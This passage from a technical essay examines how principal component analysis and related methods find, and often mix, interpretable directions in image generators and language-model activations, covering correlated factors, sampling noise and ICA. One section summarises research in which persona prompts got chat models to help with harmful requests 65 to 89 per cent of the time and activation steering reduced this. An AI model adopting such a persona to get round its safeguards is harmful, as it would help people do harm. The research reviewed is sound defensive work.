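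Chen and colleagues plausibly conclude that the subspace mixes a sycophancy signal with noise, but the lists of top tokens are weak evidence for either. The logit lens skips all the later layers, which in Gemma means more than half of the network, since the components come from layer 20 of 42. With a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand tokens, even a random direction might favour a few suggestive words. A direction whose top tokens are code fragments might still have a sensible effect after the later layers process it.

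### Averages over roles

PCA on averages has given one of the clearer results for language models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it to map the characters that a chat model can play. They listed 275 roles, from "consultant" and "gamer" to "ghost" and "hive", and wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each. Each of three open models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model classified each response as playing the role fully, playing it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it.

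Lu and colleagues then averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all response tokens. They computed separate vectors for full and partial performances of a role when there were at least ten responses of that kind. They then subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of their variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
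| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

These percentages are shares of the variance among averages, and averaging had already removed most of the variation between questions. In 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, the components of this "persona space" accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest relates to the content and syntax of the responses.

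The first component was much the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The models' activations don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared components by measuring each role's similarity to them and correlating these similarities between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component was also similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), with swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and amateurs at the other, but it was different in Gemma. For the third, the correlation was only 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama, and the paper puts question marks on its labels for that component.

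The roles at the ends of the first component suggested that it measures how closely the model is behaving like its usual helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this with responses the models gave when told to behave normally or given no system prompt. The average of these responses lay near one end of the first component, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role, but at least 27 per cent of the way in on each of the next nine components.

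They then defined an "Assistant Axis" without PCA, by subtracting the mean of the fully played roles from the average default activation. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. The calculations don't guarantee this agreement, because PCA measures differences among the roles, while the axis compares their mean with the default. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, at which only half of the squared length of one direction lies along the other, so the two directions are related but not the same.

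Steering experiments suggest that this direction affects the models' output. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically answered as an AI. Adding a vector that pointed away from the assistant end made all three more likely to claim another identity, and Qwen often invented a birthplace or years of work experience. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama's and Gemma's responses theatrical and mystical. Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. These prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time without steering, and much less often when the vector pointed towards the assistant end.

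Most of these experiments used the separately defined axis, but Lu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them with the first component. The component did worse in one important test, in which they raised an activation's score on the direction to a set minimum whenever it was lower, instead of adding a vector. With the axis, this removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful responses in Qwen and Llama without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability, but it removed fewer in both models with the first component. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the first component also didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and steering the base version with it had ambiguous effects. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the axis to anyone who wants to repeat the work with another model.

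The components also depend on the list of roles. If 20 of 400 roles were animals, the difference between the average for animals and the average for the other roles would add about 5 per cent of its squared length to the variance. With 200 animals, it would add 25 per cent and might become the first component, even though the model was the same. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete, but they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of roles, using the average difference between responses that show a trait and responses that avoid it. The first component again had assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, at one end and traits such as impulsive and bitter at the other.

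(Centring does no harm in this last analysis. It removes what all 240 traits have in common, and each trait's own difference remains.)

In Gemma, PCA gave similar components before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the components come from the original training text. However, both sets of activations were recorded on the same responses, which the assistant version had written, so some of the similarity may reflect the text rather than the models.

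### PCA against simpler methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared PCA with other ways of finding a direction for a named concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and had a language model write 72 training responses that expressed each concept and 72 that didn't. They then tested how well each method could detect the concept in new text, including text that used a related word in a different sense, and steer the Gemma model towards it.

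A judge model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the final score 0, so a response that repeats the concept in every sentence but doesn't follow the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

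For detection, the difference between the two groups' means was among the best methods. For steering, ordinary prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means on both tasks. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the results, linear probes (classifiers trained on the labelled activations) also beat sparse autoencoders at detection, and PCA did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders, on both tasks.

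This result is weaker evidence about PCA than it seems, because Wu and colleagues computed the component from the 72 positive responses alone, after subtracting their mean. The data therefore didn't include the difference between positive and negative examples, which the mean-difference method relies on. The first component could still point towards the concept if some tokens expressed it much more strongly than others, but otherwise it would reflect whatever else varied among the responses. The benchmark also includes a version of LAT, which runs PCA on the differences between randomly paired examples, after scaling each difference to unit length. Random pairing keeps some of the contrast between positive and negative examples but weakens it, as the worked example showed.

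*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding that sparse autoencoders perform poorly. It argues, using *AxBench*'s own ratings on Gemma 2 9B, that they can outperform simple baselines.

PCA did relatively better on a benchmark that tests whether the model uses a direction. *MIB* (2025) starts from a variable that a model might compute on the way to an answer, such as whether to carry the one when adding two-digit numbers. Each method supplies features of a layer's activations, such as raw coordinates, principal component scores or sparse autoencoder features. A learned mask selects the few features that best match the variable. The test intervenes on these features and checks whether the model's answer changes as it would if the variable had changed. If intervening on the "carry" features doesn't change the tens digit, the model doesn't use them to carry.

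Sparse autoencoders gave the worst results apart from baselines that use the whole activation vector. PCA usually beat sparse autoencoders, except on a multiple-choice task where it did very badly, but it generally did no better than the raw coordinates. A full set of principal components is a rotation of those coordinates and contains the same information, so it could help only by gathering a variable into fewer features, which on this evidence it usually doesn't do. Distributed alignment search, which uses knowledge of the variable to learn where it is represented, was best throughout.

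Two later works suggest that using the same linear directions across the whole space is part of the problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a competition based on the same benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by regions, each with its own local geometry. On the multiple-choice task, this method beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, and in Gemma it also beat PCA. Both results fit Barez and colleagues' point that the important differences between activations can depend on the context.

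### Ranking directions by their effect on text

None of these calculations ranks directions by how much they change what the model writes. For an image generator, one can measure sensitivity by comparing pictures. A language model's immediate output is a probability for every possible next token, so the natural substitute is a distance between two such distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

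$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} ,$$

where $p$ is the distribution before a change to the activations and $q$ the distribution after it. It is zero when the two are the same.

The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. For a small change $\delta$,

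$$D \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta , \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top .$$

This has the same form as the image measures, with $F$ weighting the changes in the output. $F$ gives no weight to raising every logit by the same amount, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. It gives little weight to changes among tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose.

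The same direction can strongly affect the output in one sentence and hardly affect it in another. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", and a step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.4 relative to "no". If "yes" had a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the step is about 0.02. If it had a probability of 0.99, the divergence is about 0.0008, or 25 times smaller, because the same logit change shifts a probability near 1 much less. A general ranking of directions therefore has to average the effect of a fixed-size step over many texts and positions. Multiplying this average by a component's variance gives an estimate of its actual influence on the output, provided that its scores don't tend to be large where the model is most or least sensitive.

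The swapping test described earlier for image generators avoids this approximation. In a language model, the test takes the replacement score from another text and uses the divergence to measure the change in the output.

Measuring a direction's effect only on the next token can be misleading. A direction that makes a model open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" may cause a large divergence at the first token without changing the substance of the response, while one that makes the model more sycophantic may barely affect the opening but change the conclusion three paragraphs later. Partly for this reason, Lu et al. and Wu et al. had judges read complete responses, which is slower and introduces the judges' own errors.

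One can also measure the effect on a later layer instead of on the text. One searches for the vector of a fixed length that changes the later activations most when added to an earlier layer. If the length is very small, this vector points along the leading right singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) builds a complete set of directions from this idea. The method removes directions that don't affect the output, aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, and orders them by their effect on the next layer. It is meant to describe the network so that each direction influences only a few others. In two small networks, one for modular arithmetic and one for image classification, it isolated the directions relevant to the computation, and some of them could be interpreted.

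Ranking directions by their effect on later computation has not worked well on language models so far. In GPT-2 small and an even smaller model trained on children's stories, the directions sometimes influenced fewer other directions than principal components do, but the connections were still dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret. Wang and Ponce's study of images had a similar result. Both language models were tiny by current standards, so the results may differ on a larger one.

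## How one component comes to mix several factors

PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the vectors, so it can give each semantic factor its own component only if the factors are uncorrelated, have different variances, and act along straight lines at right angles to each other. There must also be no more factors than the space has dimensions. Two-dimensional examples are enough to show what goes wrong when one of these conditions fails.

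### Factors that vary together

Suppose one coordinate of a code sets how sporty a car looks and another sets how open the road behind it is. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1),$$

with variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. The correlation changes the variances but not the directions. A correlation of 0.01 puts the components at exactly 45 degrees to the two factors, just as a correlation of 0.9 does. For any positive $\rho$, the first component makes the car sportier and the road more open by equal amounts, even though each factor has a coordinate of its own.

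Unequal variances reduce the tilt. If the variances are $a$ and $b$ and the covariance is $c$, the angle $\theta$ between the first component and the stronger factor satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a-b} .$$

Suppose two factors have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is then 1, and the first component tilts about 17 degrees away from the stronger factor's direction. A unit step along this component changes the stronger factor by 0.48 of its standard deviation and the weaker one by 0.29 of its own, so relative to its usual range, the weaker factor changes 60 per cent as much as the stronger one.

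Härkönen and colleagues found this pairing in a model trained on pictures of cars. Making a car sportier also made the road behind it more open, while making it more family-oriented placed it in woods or city streets. They thought this plausibly reflects how marketing photographs show cars. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth too. Moving a "gender" slider for faces toward male seemed to put the person in front of a microphone, and moving it toward female made the picture a more frontal portrait.

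They also found combinations of attributes that the model did not produce. A "wrinkles" slider aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's, and sliders for makeup and lipstick did little or nothing to male faces. When they combined the first component, which roughly controls masculinity, with the 19th, which roughly controls age, every combination worked except a masculine little boy. Here a slider's effect depends on the starting face, which is a different problem from a tilted axis.

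### Factors whose directions are not at right angles

A component can also mix independent factors. Suppose two independent factors, each with variance 1, act along unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are 60 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is $f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top$, and its eigenvectors point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. Moving along the first component raises both factors equally, while moving along the second raises one and lowers the other.

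The variances along the components are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as for the sporty cars with $\rho = 0.5$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie at 15 and 75 degrees to the horizontal, the two covariance matrices are identical, so PCA can't distinguish correlated factors on perpendicular axes from independent factors on axes that aren't perpendicular.

Making one factor stronger helps the first component more than the second. If the factor along $f_1$ has variance 4 instead of 1, the first component lies only 7 degrees from $f_1$. The second component has to be perpendicular to the first, so it lies 37 degrees from $f_2$. A unit step along the second component raises the weaker factor by 1.15 and lowers the stronger one by 0.69. Later components can therefore mix factors even when the first closely matches one.

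### Components with nearly equal variance

PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary when two eigenvalues are equal. When they are merely close, the data do prefer one pair of axes, but a slightly different sample may prefer another. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the components can turn. Write $C$ for the true covariance matrix, $\hat C$ for the estimate from a sample, and $\Theta$ for the largest angle between the subspaces spanned by their first $q$ components. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses,

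$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{2\,\|\hat C - C\|}{\lambda_q - \lambda_{q+1}} ,$$

where $\|\hat C - C\|$ is the most that the error matrix can stretch a unit vector. In words, the sine of the angle is at most twice the error in the covariance matrix divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside it. This version comes from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, and it needs only a gap between the true eigenvalues, whereas the original theorem also involves the estimated ones.

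In a sample of 400 points, two uncorrelated factors with variances of 1.05 and 0.95 typically show a covariance of about 0.05 by chance. If the factors lie on perpendicular axes, a covariance of 0.05 turns the estimated components by 22.5 degrees. The bound on the sine of this angle is $2 \times 0.05 / 0.1 = 1$, which rules out no angle. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the same covariance turns the components by less than 3 degrees. The sine of that angle is 0.05, and the bound is 0.1.

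*Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the problem of repeated eigenvalues. Two components with close eigenvalues may be unstable individually while the plane they span is stable, as long as every other eigenvalue is well separated from theirs. In that case, it would be sensible to name the plane or give no name at all, rather than name each component.

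Climate researchers often see this happen because they run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions and apply PCA to each run. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, looked at winter air pressure over the North Atlantic. In a reconstruction of the actual weather, the second component (the East Atlantic pattern) holds 14.9 per cent of the variance and the third (the Scandinavian pattern) holds 11.5 per cent. One run of a climate model gave the two patterns in that order, but another run reversed them. A common rule of thumb puts the standard error of an eigenvalue at $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ independent observations. If each of the 44 winters counts as one observation, the error on 14.9 is about 3.2 percentage points, almost as large as the gap of 3.4 between the two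 components.

Shields and colleagues counted how often climate model runs reversed the observed order of two South Pacific patterns whose shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point. The rate was 0 per cent for one model, 54 per cent for another and 93 per cent for a third. Only a rate near 50 per cent suggests that chance decides the order. The third model has a fairly stable order that is the reverse of the observed one. When the researchers first subtracted the average over all runs to isolate natural variability, the third model's rate fell to 43 per cent.

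Their main fix is to match each new component to a reference pattern instead of relying on its rank. This resolves most cases, although different measures of similarity sometimes pick different matches. Anyone comparing components from two sets of prompts could do the same before deciding that "component 3" has changed meaning. But matching can't recover components that have blended with each other.

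### Curved factors, and too many factors

Suppose a factor $t$, such as the left-to-right angle of a head, varies evenly between −1 and 1 and moves the code along the curve $(t, t^2)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.33 and 0.09, so PCA returns the horizontal and vertical axes as two components, although only one factor varies. The second component is high for heads turned far in either direction and low for heads facing forwards.

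If background brightness also acts along the vertical axis, independently of $t^2$ and with a variance of 0.09, the second component combines $t^2$ and brightness, and each contributes half of its variance. The images with the highest scores on this component will include strongly turned heads and bright backgrounds.

The spread of the codes in small neighbourhoods distinguishes a bend from a separate factor. If $t$ is restricted to the range from $-r$ to $r$, the standard deviation is $0.58r$ along the first axis and, because of the bend, $0.30r^2$ along the second. Halving $r$ halves the spread along the first axis and quarters it along the second. Li and colleagues use this to estimate how many dimensions a cloud of codes really has. They compute the spread in balls of increasing radius and count the directions in which it grows in proportion to the radius. They discard directions in which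 it grows with the square of the radius, which they attribute to curvature, and those in which it hardly grows, which they attribute to noise.

A space can also have too few dimensions for its factors. For example, three independent factors of equal variance might lie in a plane, along directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The variance is then the same in every direction, so the components are arbitrary, and there are only two of them for three factors. Even a component exactly along the first factor would be ambiguous, because raising that factor by one unit produces the same step as raising the second by one and lowering the third by one. The geometry alone doesn't determine which description is right. But if the factors are rarely active at the same time, as sparse autoencoders assume, the points lie mostly along three lines, and the description with a single active factor becomes the natural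 one.

### Whether the method, the model or the training data is responsible

When one component makes a car sportier and also puts it on an open road, PCA may have combined two directions that work separately in the generator. Or the generator may be unable to change the car without changing the road, perhaps because sporty cars and open roads almost always appear together in the training photographs.

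One can compare the generator with its training data by labelling images from both and counting how many sports cars have woods behind them. Suppose the figure is 10 per cent in the training photographs. If it is also 10 per cent in the generated images, the generator has reproduced a correlation in its data. If it is 1 per cent, the generator has exaggerated that correlation. Härkönen and colleagues give no such counts, so their explanation about marketing photographs remains a reasonable guess.

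To check PCA, one can look for another direction that changes only the car. Labels help, but the result depends on how one uses them. In the example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.5, the average code of sporty cars minus the average code of other cars points along (1, 0.5), since sporty cars also have more open roads on average. That direction is 27 degrees from the sportiness axis, which is closer than PCA's 45 degrees but still mixed. A multiple regression that predicts sportiness from both coordinates gives (1, 0), which is exactly the sportiness axis. This dependence on method may partly explain why directions learned from labelled images, such as the one for glasses that mostly changed apparent age, can be as entangled as principal components. If even the regression direction changes the road, the generator probably draws sporty cars and open roads together.

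The mixing in GANSpace's examples doesn't always have the same cause. The face model's second component changed gender less when applied only to the earliest layers, so its mixture of head rotation and gender comes largely from applying it to every layer. In the car model, the background changed with the car's sportiness even when edits were restricted to certain layers. PCA is therefore less likely to be the cause there, but the result doesn't show whether the model or its training data is responsible.

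The distribution of codes suggests why the masculine boy is missing. The scores in this model are nearly independent in pairs, so codes with a high score for masculinity and a low one for age should occur about as often as the two scores separately would suggest, but the generator produces something else from them. Rotating the axes can't fix this, because the problem is in how the network turns codes into faces. It may not be a fault, since much of what makes an adult face look masculine, such as a beard, doesn't occur on small children, and a generator trained on photographs has no examples to learn from.

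### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without labels, no method can separate the factors for every possible generator.

The simplest case has two independent factors $a$ and $b$, both with a standard normal distribution. Define

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2} .$$

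The variables $a'$ and $b'$ are also independent and standard normal. If one generator draws images from $a$ and $b$, a second can compute $a$ and $b$ from $a'$ and $b'$ and draw the same images. Both generators produce every image with the same probability, so no number of images is enough to determine which pair was used. A representation that separates $a$ from $b$ must mix $a'$ with $b'$.

Locatello and colleagues extended this to independent factors with any continuous distribution. They stretch each factor's scale until its distribution is normal, rotate the factors, and then undo the stretching. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but changing any one old factor changes all of the new ones, and infinitely many transformations have this property.

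Separation can still succeed despite the theorem. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues explain that the theorem doesn't account for whatever structure real generators have, and that some methods may naturally arrive at the right solution. The theorem does show that success requires something beyond the images, such as labels, weaker hints like pairs of images known to differ in one factor, or assumptions built into the method that happen to suit the data. PCA has built-in assumptions of this kind. It recovers the factors exactly, up to sign, if they are uncorrelated, lie on perpendicular straight axes and have different variances, but whether the factors in a particular model meet these conditions is an open question.

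*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, notes that the theorem covers only independent factors, but says a similar result probably holds for dependent ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to correlated factors like the cars and their roads, though I see no reason to think they are easier to separate.

### Directions scored against known factors

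People can disagree about which factors describe a real photograph, but researchers can train a generator on artificial images whose factors they chose. Khrulkov and colleagues did this in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021). They took GANs that had not been trained to separate factors, applied several existing methods for finding directions, and trained an encoder to predict an image's position along those directions. They then scored the encoder's output against the known factors.

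The results were competitive with those of methods designed to learn separate factors from the start, and required less delicate tuning. Some directions in the GANs correlated almost perfectly with exactly one factor, which Khrulkov and colleagues found quite surprising and did not explain. Given the impossibility theorem, this suggests that the architecture or training of GANs supplies some of the assumptions that help separate factors. However, the finding applies to the collection of methods as a whole, not to principal components in particular.

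*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) used the same procedure to compare GANSpace, SeFa and other methods on StyleGAN2. Its datasets included Shapes3D, which has six known factors, and MPI3D, which has seven. The scores measure the directions only indirectly, because the encoder can add its own errors.

Both datasets contain every combination of factor values equally often, so the factors are independent by design. For example, each object colour appears with each wall colour. The datasets therefore don't test how a method handles correlated factors, which may be the most important problem in photographs. A method that does well on Shapes3D could still combine sports cars and open roads in one component when applied to photographs.

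### Looking for independence instead of variance

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the most obvious replacement for PCA. It first whitens the data, dividing each principal component score by its standard deviation so that the variance is the same in every direction. It then searches for the rotation that makes the scores as far from normally distributed as possible. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to normal than the quantities themselves, so the least normal directions are the most likely to contain a single factor.

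Excess kurtosis is a common measure of departure from normality. It is zero for a normal distribution and large when a score is usually near its average but occasionally extreme. A factor present in 1 per cent of cases and absent in the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, while an equal mixture of two such factors has about 48. A method that maximises kurtosis will therefore select the unmixed directions over the mixed one.

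ICA can recover independent factors whose directions are 60 degrees apart, or whose variances are equal, as long as at most one is normally distributed. If two factors are each spread evenly over a range, the points fill a parallelogram, and ICA can find the directions of its sides. The transformation in Locatello and colleagues' proof doesn't prevent this, because it is nonlinear for such factors and ICA allows only linear mixtures. Two normal factors instead form an ellipse, which has no sides from which ICA could recover their directions. ICA also can't reliably recover correlated factors, because it assumes independence, and the standard version can't return more components than there are dimensions.

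Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. Judging by eye, they found that ICA with 100 components gave more varied and less entangled edits in StyleGAN2 than PCA did, including controls for weight, brightness and background that they had not found with PCA. With only 20 ICA components, the edits were more entangled.

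| Directions in StyleGAN2 | FID, strength between −3 and 3 | FID, strength between −6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 500 components | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| ICA, 20 components | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| ICA, 100 components | 20.13 | 25.43 |

Palaev and colleagues treat lower scores as a sign of better edits. But a slider that did nothing would get a perfect score of zero, and one that aged every face without altering anything else would score worse. ICA with 100 components may have scored well only because its edits were weaker. Since the score doesn't measure separation, the only evidence of separation is the judgement by eye.

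ICA may also have had little structure to exploit. The principal component scores of the StyleGAN2 face model are roughly bell-shaped and nearly independent in pairs, so whitening them produces a nearly round cloud that looks much the same under any rotation. Small departures from normality could still have guided ICA to better directions, but showing this would require a comparison with random rotations of the same whitened scores. Palaev and colleagues also applied ICA to a layer of 16,384 values in a second, lighter GAN, where increasing the number of components from 500 to 1,000 improved the separation only slightly.

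### ICA on language models

Language model activations are more promising, because their values along many directions are far from normally distributed. Along a direction that responds to semicolons, for example, the value is near its average for almost every token and extreme for a few. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Standard ICA software often fails to converge on such data, and in GPT-2 it converged for only two of the 12 layers. Scaling every activation to the same length raised this to eight, and accepting layers in which 95 per cent of the components had converged raised it to ten.

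They then randomly picked 50 of the settled components from each model and tried to name them. An annotator looked at the tokens with extreme scores, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component. For example, the component labelled "after" in GPT-2 responded strongly to "The puppy ran after the ball" and weakly when "through" replaced "after". The annotator labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 with fresh prompts, which supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six. The second expert often made the labels narrower, for example changing "Water, Removed", which looks like a mixture, to just the token "water".

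The labels cover only the end of each component with the most extreme score, so the opposite end could respond to something else. Many labels describe simple things, such as the word "very" or the letter Z. The eight components without a clear label tended to be closest to a normal distribution. Six of them had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with one of the 127 with confident labels. This fits the idea that departure from normality helps to find directions people can name. But Liu and Han didn't audit any principal components in the same way, so we can't tell from the audit how much easier ICA's components are to name.

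The comparison with PCA comes from a different test, sparse probing. For a category such as world news, this test selects the few components whose scores best separate articles in the category from other articles, then trains a classifier on those scores alone. Over eight datasets, ICA consistently gave higher accuracy than PCA in all three models, and it was competitive with published sparse autoencoders.

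ICA therefore gathers information about these categories into fewer components than PCA does, but each component may still mix factors. A component that responded to both world news and legal documents could still be excellent at picking out world news from a set of news articles. Liu and Han also ran a more direct test of mixing, in which they deleted components to see how selectively they could remove a category. In this test they compared ICA only with sparse autoencoders. ICA did better when they deleted a small or moderate number of components, though they warn that the test is sensitive to its settings.

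### Fitting components to one region at a time

Neither PCA nor ICA can follow a curve with a single straight direction. A natural response is to divide the space into regions small enough that each is nearly flat, and to find directions within each one. *From Directions to Regions* does this for language models with a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the activations as a collection of overlapping clouds. In cloud $k$, an activation is

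$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cloud, the ten columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and $z$ holds the position along them. The largest versions use 32,000 clouds, and training each version took 100 million activations.

Some clouds covered a single word. In the cloud for "National", for example, the local directions distinguished the word's uses in the names of sports leagues, historic registers and political committees. Other clouds covered a broad subject such as film genres. A concept could extend over several clouds. For 61 per cent of the clouds tested, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme as the cloud itself, and for 20 per cent all three did. Emotions occupied a neighbourhood of clouds, with separate ones for happiness and surprise.

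The local directions have the same freedom as components with equal eigenvalues. If $Q$ is any rotation of the ten columns, then

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top = W_k W_k^\top ,$$

so $W_k$ and $W_k Q$ describe exactly the same cloud. Training the model again could return different directions that mix the factors differently. The paper accepts this and treats the subspace as the meaningful object, although it also labels the two ends of individual directions.

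The method did better than PCA on tests of whether intervening on the activations can change a single fact about an entity. In Gemma 2 2B it scored 85.7 against PCA's 70.0 for continent, 64.0 against 56.0 for language and 60.0 against 53.0 for country. The gains were similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the centres alone gave 86, 64 and 59 in Gemma, so the local directions contributed almost nothing. The advantage therefore seems to come from knowing which region an activation is in, and not from cleaner directions within the region. The directions did matter for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, where the score fell from 80 to 39 without them. PCA was also most competitive on this task, and in Llama it beat the new method by 74.3 to 70.5.

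In image generators, local components still mixed factors, and Li and colleagues' measurements suggest why. In the wild-animal model from their user study, the codes within a neighbourhood had about five dimensions and no significant curvature at the scale chosen for that model. Choosing a small neighbourhood removes the curvature, but PCA within it still returns perpendicular directions of greatest variance. If ear shape and fur colour vary together among the foxes in one neighbourhood, the local component will mix them just as a global one would.

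## Components that reflect noise, smoothness or scale

PCA returns an ordered list of components for any data, even when no direction in the data is special. The first component may then reflect sampling noise, the similarity of neighbouring points in a series, or the units of a single coordinate.

### Chance in the sample

Suppose someone draws 1,024 vectors with 512 independent coordinates, each with a true variance of 1. The variance is the same in every direction, so the true eigenvalues are all 1, but the eigenvalues of the sample are not. When the number of dimensions $p$ and the number of vectors $n$ are both large, the sample eigenvalues spread over what statisticians call the Marchenko–Pastur range, from

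$$(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad (1+\sqrt\gamma)^2, \qquad \gamma = p/n .$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.5, so the range is about 0.09 to 2.91. The first component appears to have 34 times the variance of the last, although the two directions are equivalent.

The spread is this wide because PCA fits its directions to the sample. The variance of 1,024 values along a direction fixed in advance would typically differ from the true value of 1 by only 0.04. PCA instead searches all directions in a 512-dimensional space for the one along which this sample happens to vary most. In a fresh sample, the variance along that component would be about 1.

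Now suppose one direction really does have a larger variance, $\lambda$, while all the others keep a variance of 1. *Sparse PCA* and other theoretical works call this the spiked model. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the values that the first sample eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ and the cosine $c$ between the first component and the true direction approach in large samples:

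$$\hat\lambda \to \lambda\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\lambda - 1}\right), \qquad c^2 \to \frac{1 - \gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\lambda-1)} .$$

These formulas apply only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1 + \sqrt\gamma$, which is 1.71 when $\gamma = 0.5$. At or below that threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the upper edge of the noise range, and its eigenvector becomes orthogonal to the true direction (*Sparse PCA*, 2024).

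| True variance of the special direction | First sample eigenvalue | Angle between component and true direction | Variance along the component in fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91 | 90° | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 55° | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 33° | 2.40 |
| 10 | 10.56 | 14° | 9.47 |

So the first component can entirely miss a direction with 50 per cent more variance than any other. Rearranging the threshold gives $n > p/(\lambda-1)^2$, so recovering any part of this direction would take more than 2,048 vectors. A direction with 10 per cent more variance than the rest would need more than 51,200.

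Härkönen and colleagues had enough data to avoid this problem. With a million codes in 512 dimensions, noise alone would spread eigenvalues that should all equal 1 only from 0.96 to 1.05. Studies of language models are often much more vulnerable to it, because they use few examples and thousands of coordinates. *Sampling Reveals Style* computed components from 30 responses. If the layer had 4,096 coordinates with equal noise in each, a direction would need almost 13 times the variance of the others before PCA could recover any part of it.

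But noise of this kind can't explain why four components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance among Gemma's 448 role vectors in Lu and colleagues' study. The first four components of 400 vectors of pure noise, equal in each of 5,000 dimensions, would account for less than 2 per cent.

The formulas assume that the noise is the same in every direction and has no extreme values, but activations probably meet neither condition. Noise concentrated in a few directions produces large leading eigenvalues however many samples one collects.

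### Why smooth data give waves

Data often come in an order, such as time, position in a text or depth in a network, and neighbouring points tend to resemble each other. This resemblance is enough to give the components a characteristic shape.

Take twelve points on a ring, like the months of the year, and suppose that the similarity between two points depends only on the distance $d$ between them. Call it $K(d)$. Multiply the $12 \times 12$ matrix of similarities by a wave with entries $\cos(2\pi k j/12)$, where $j$ is the position and $k$ is the number of cycles around the ring. Entry $i$ of the result is

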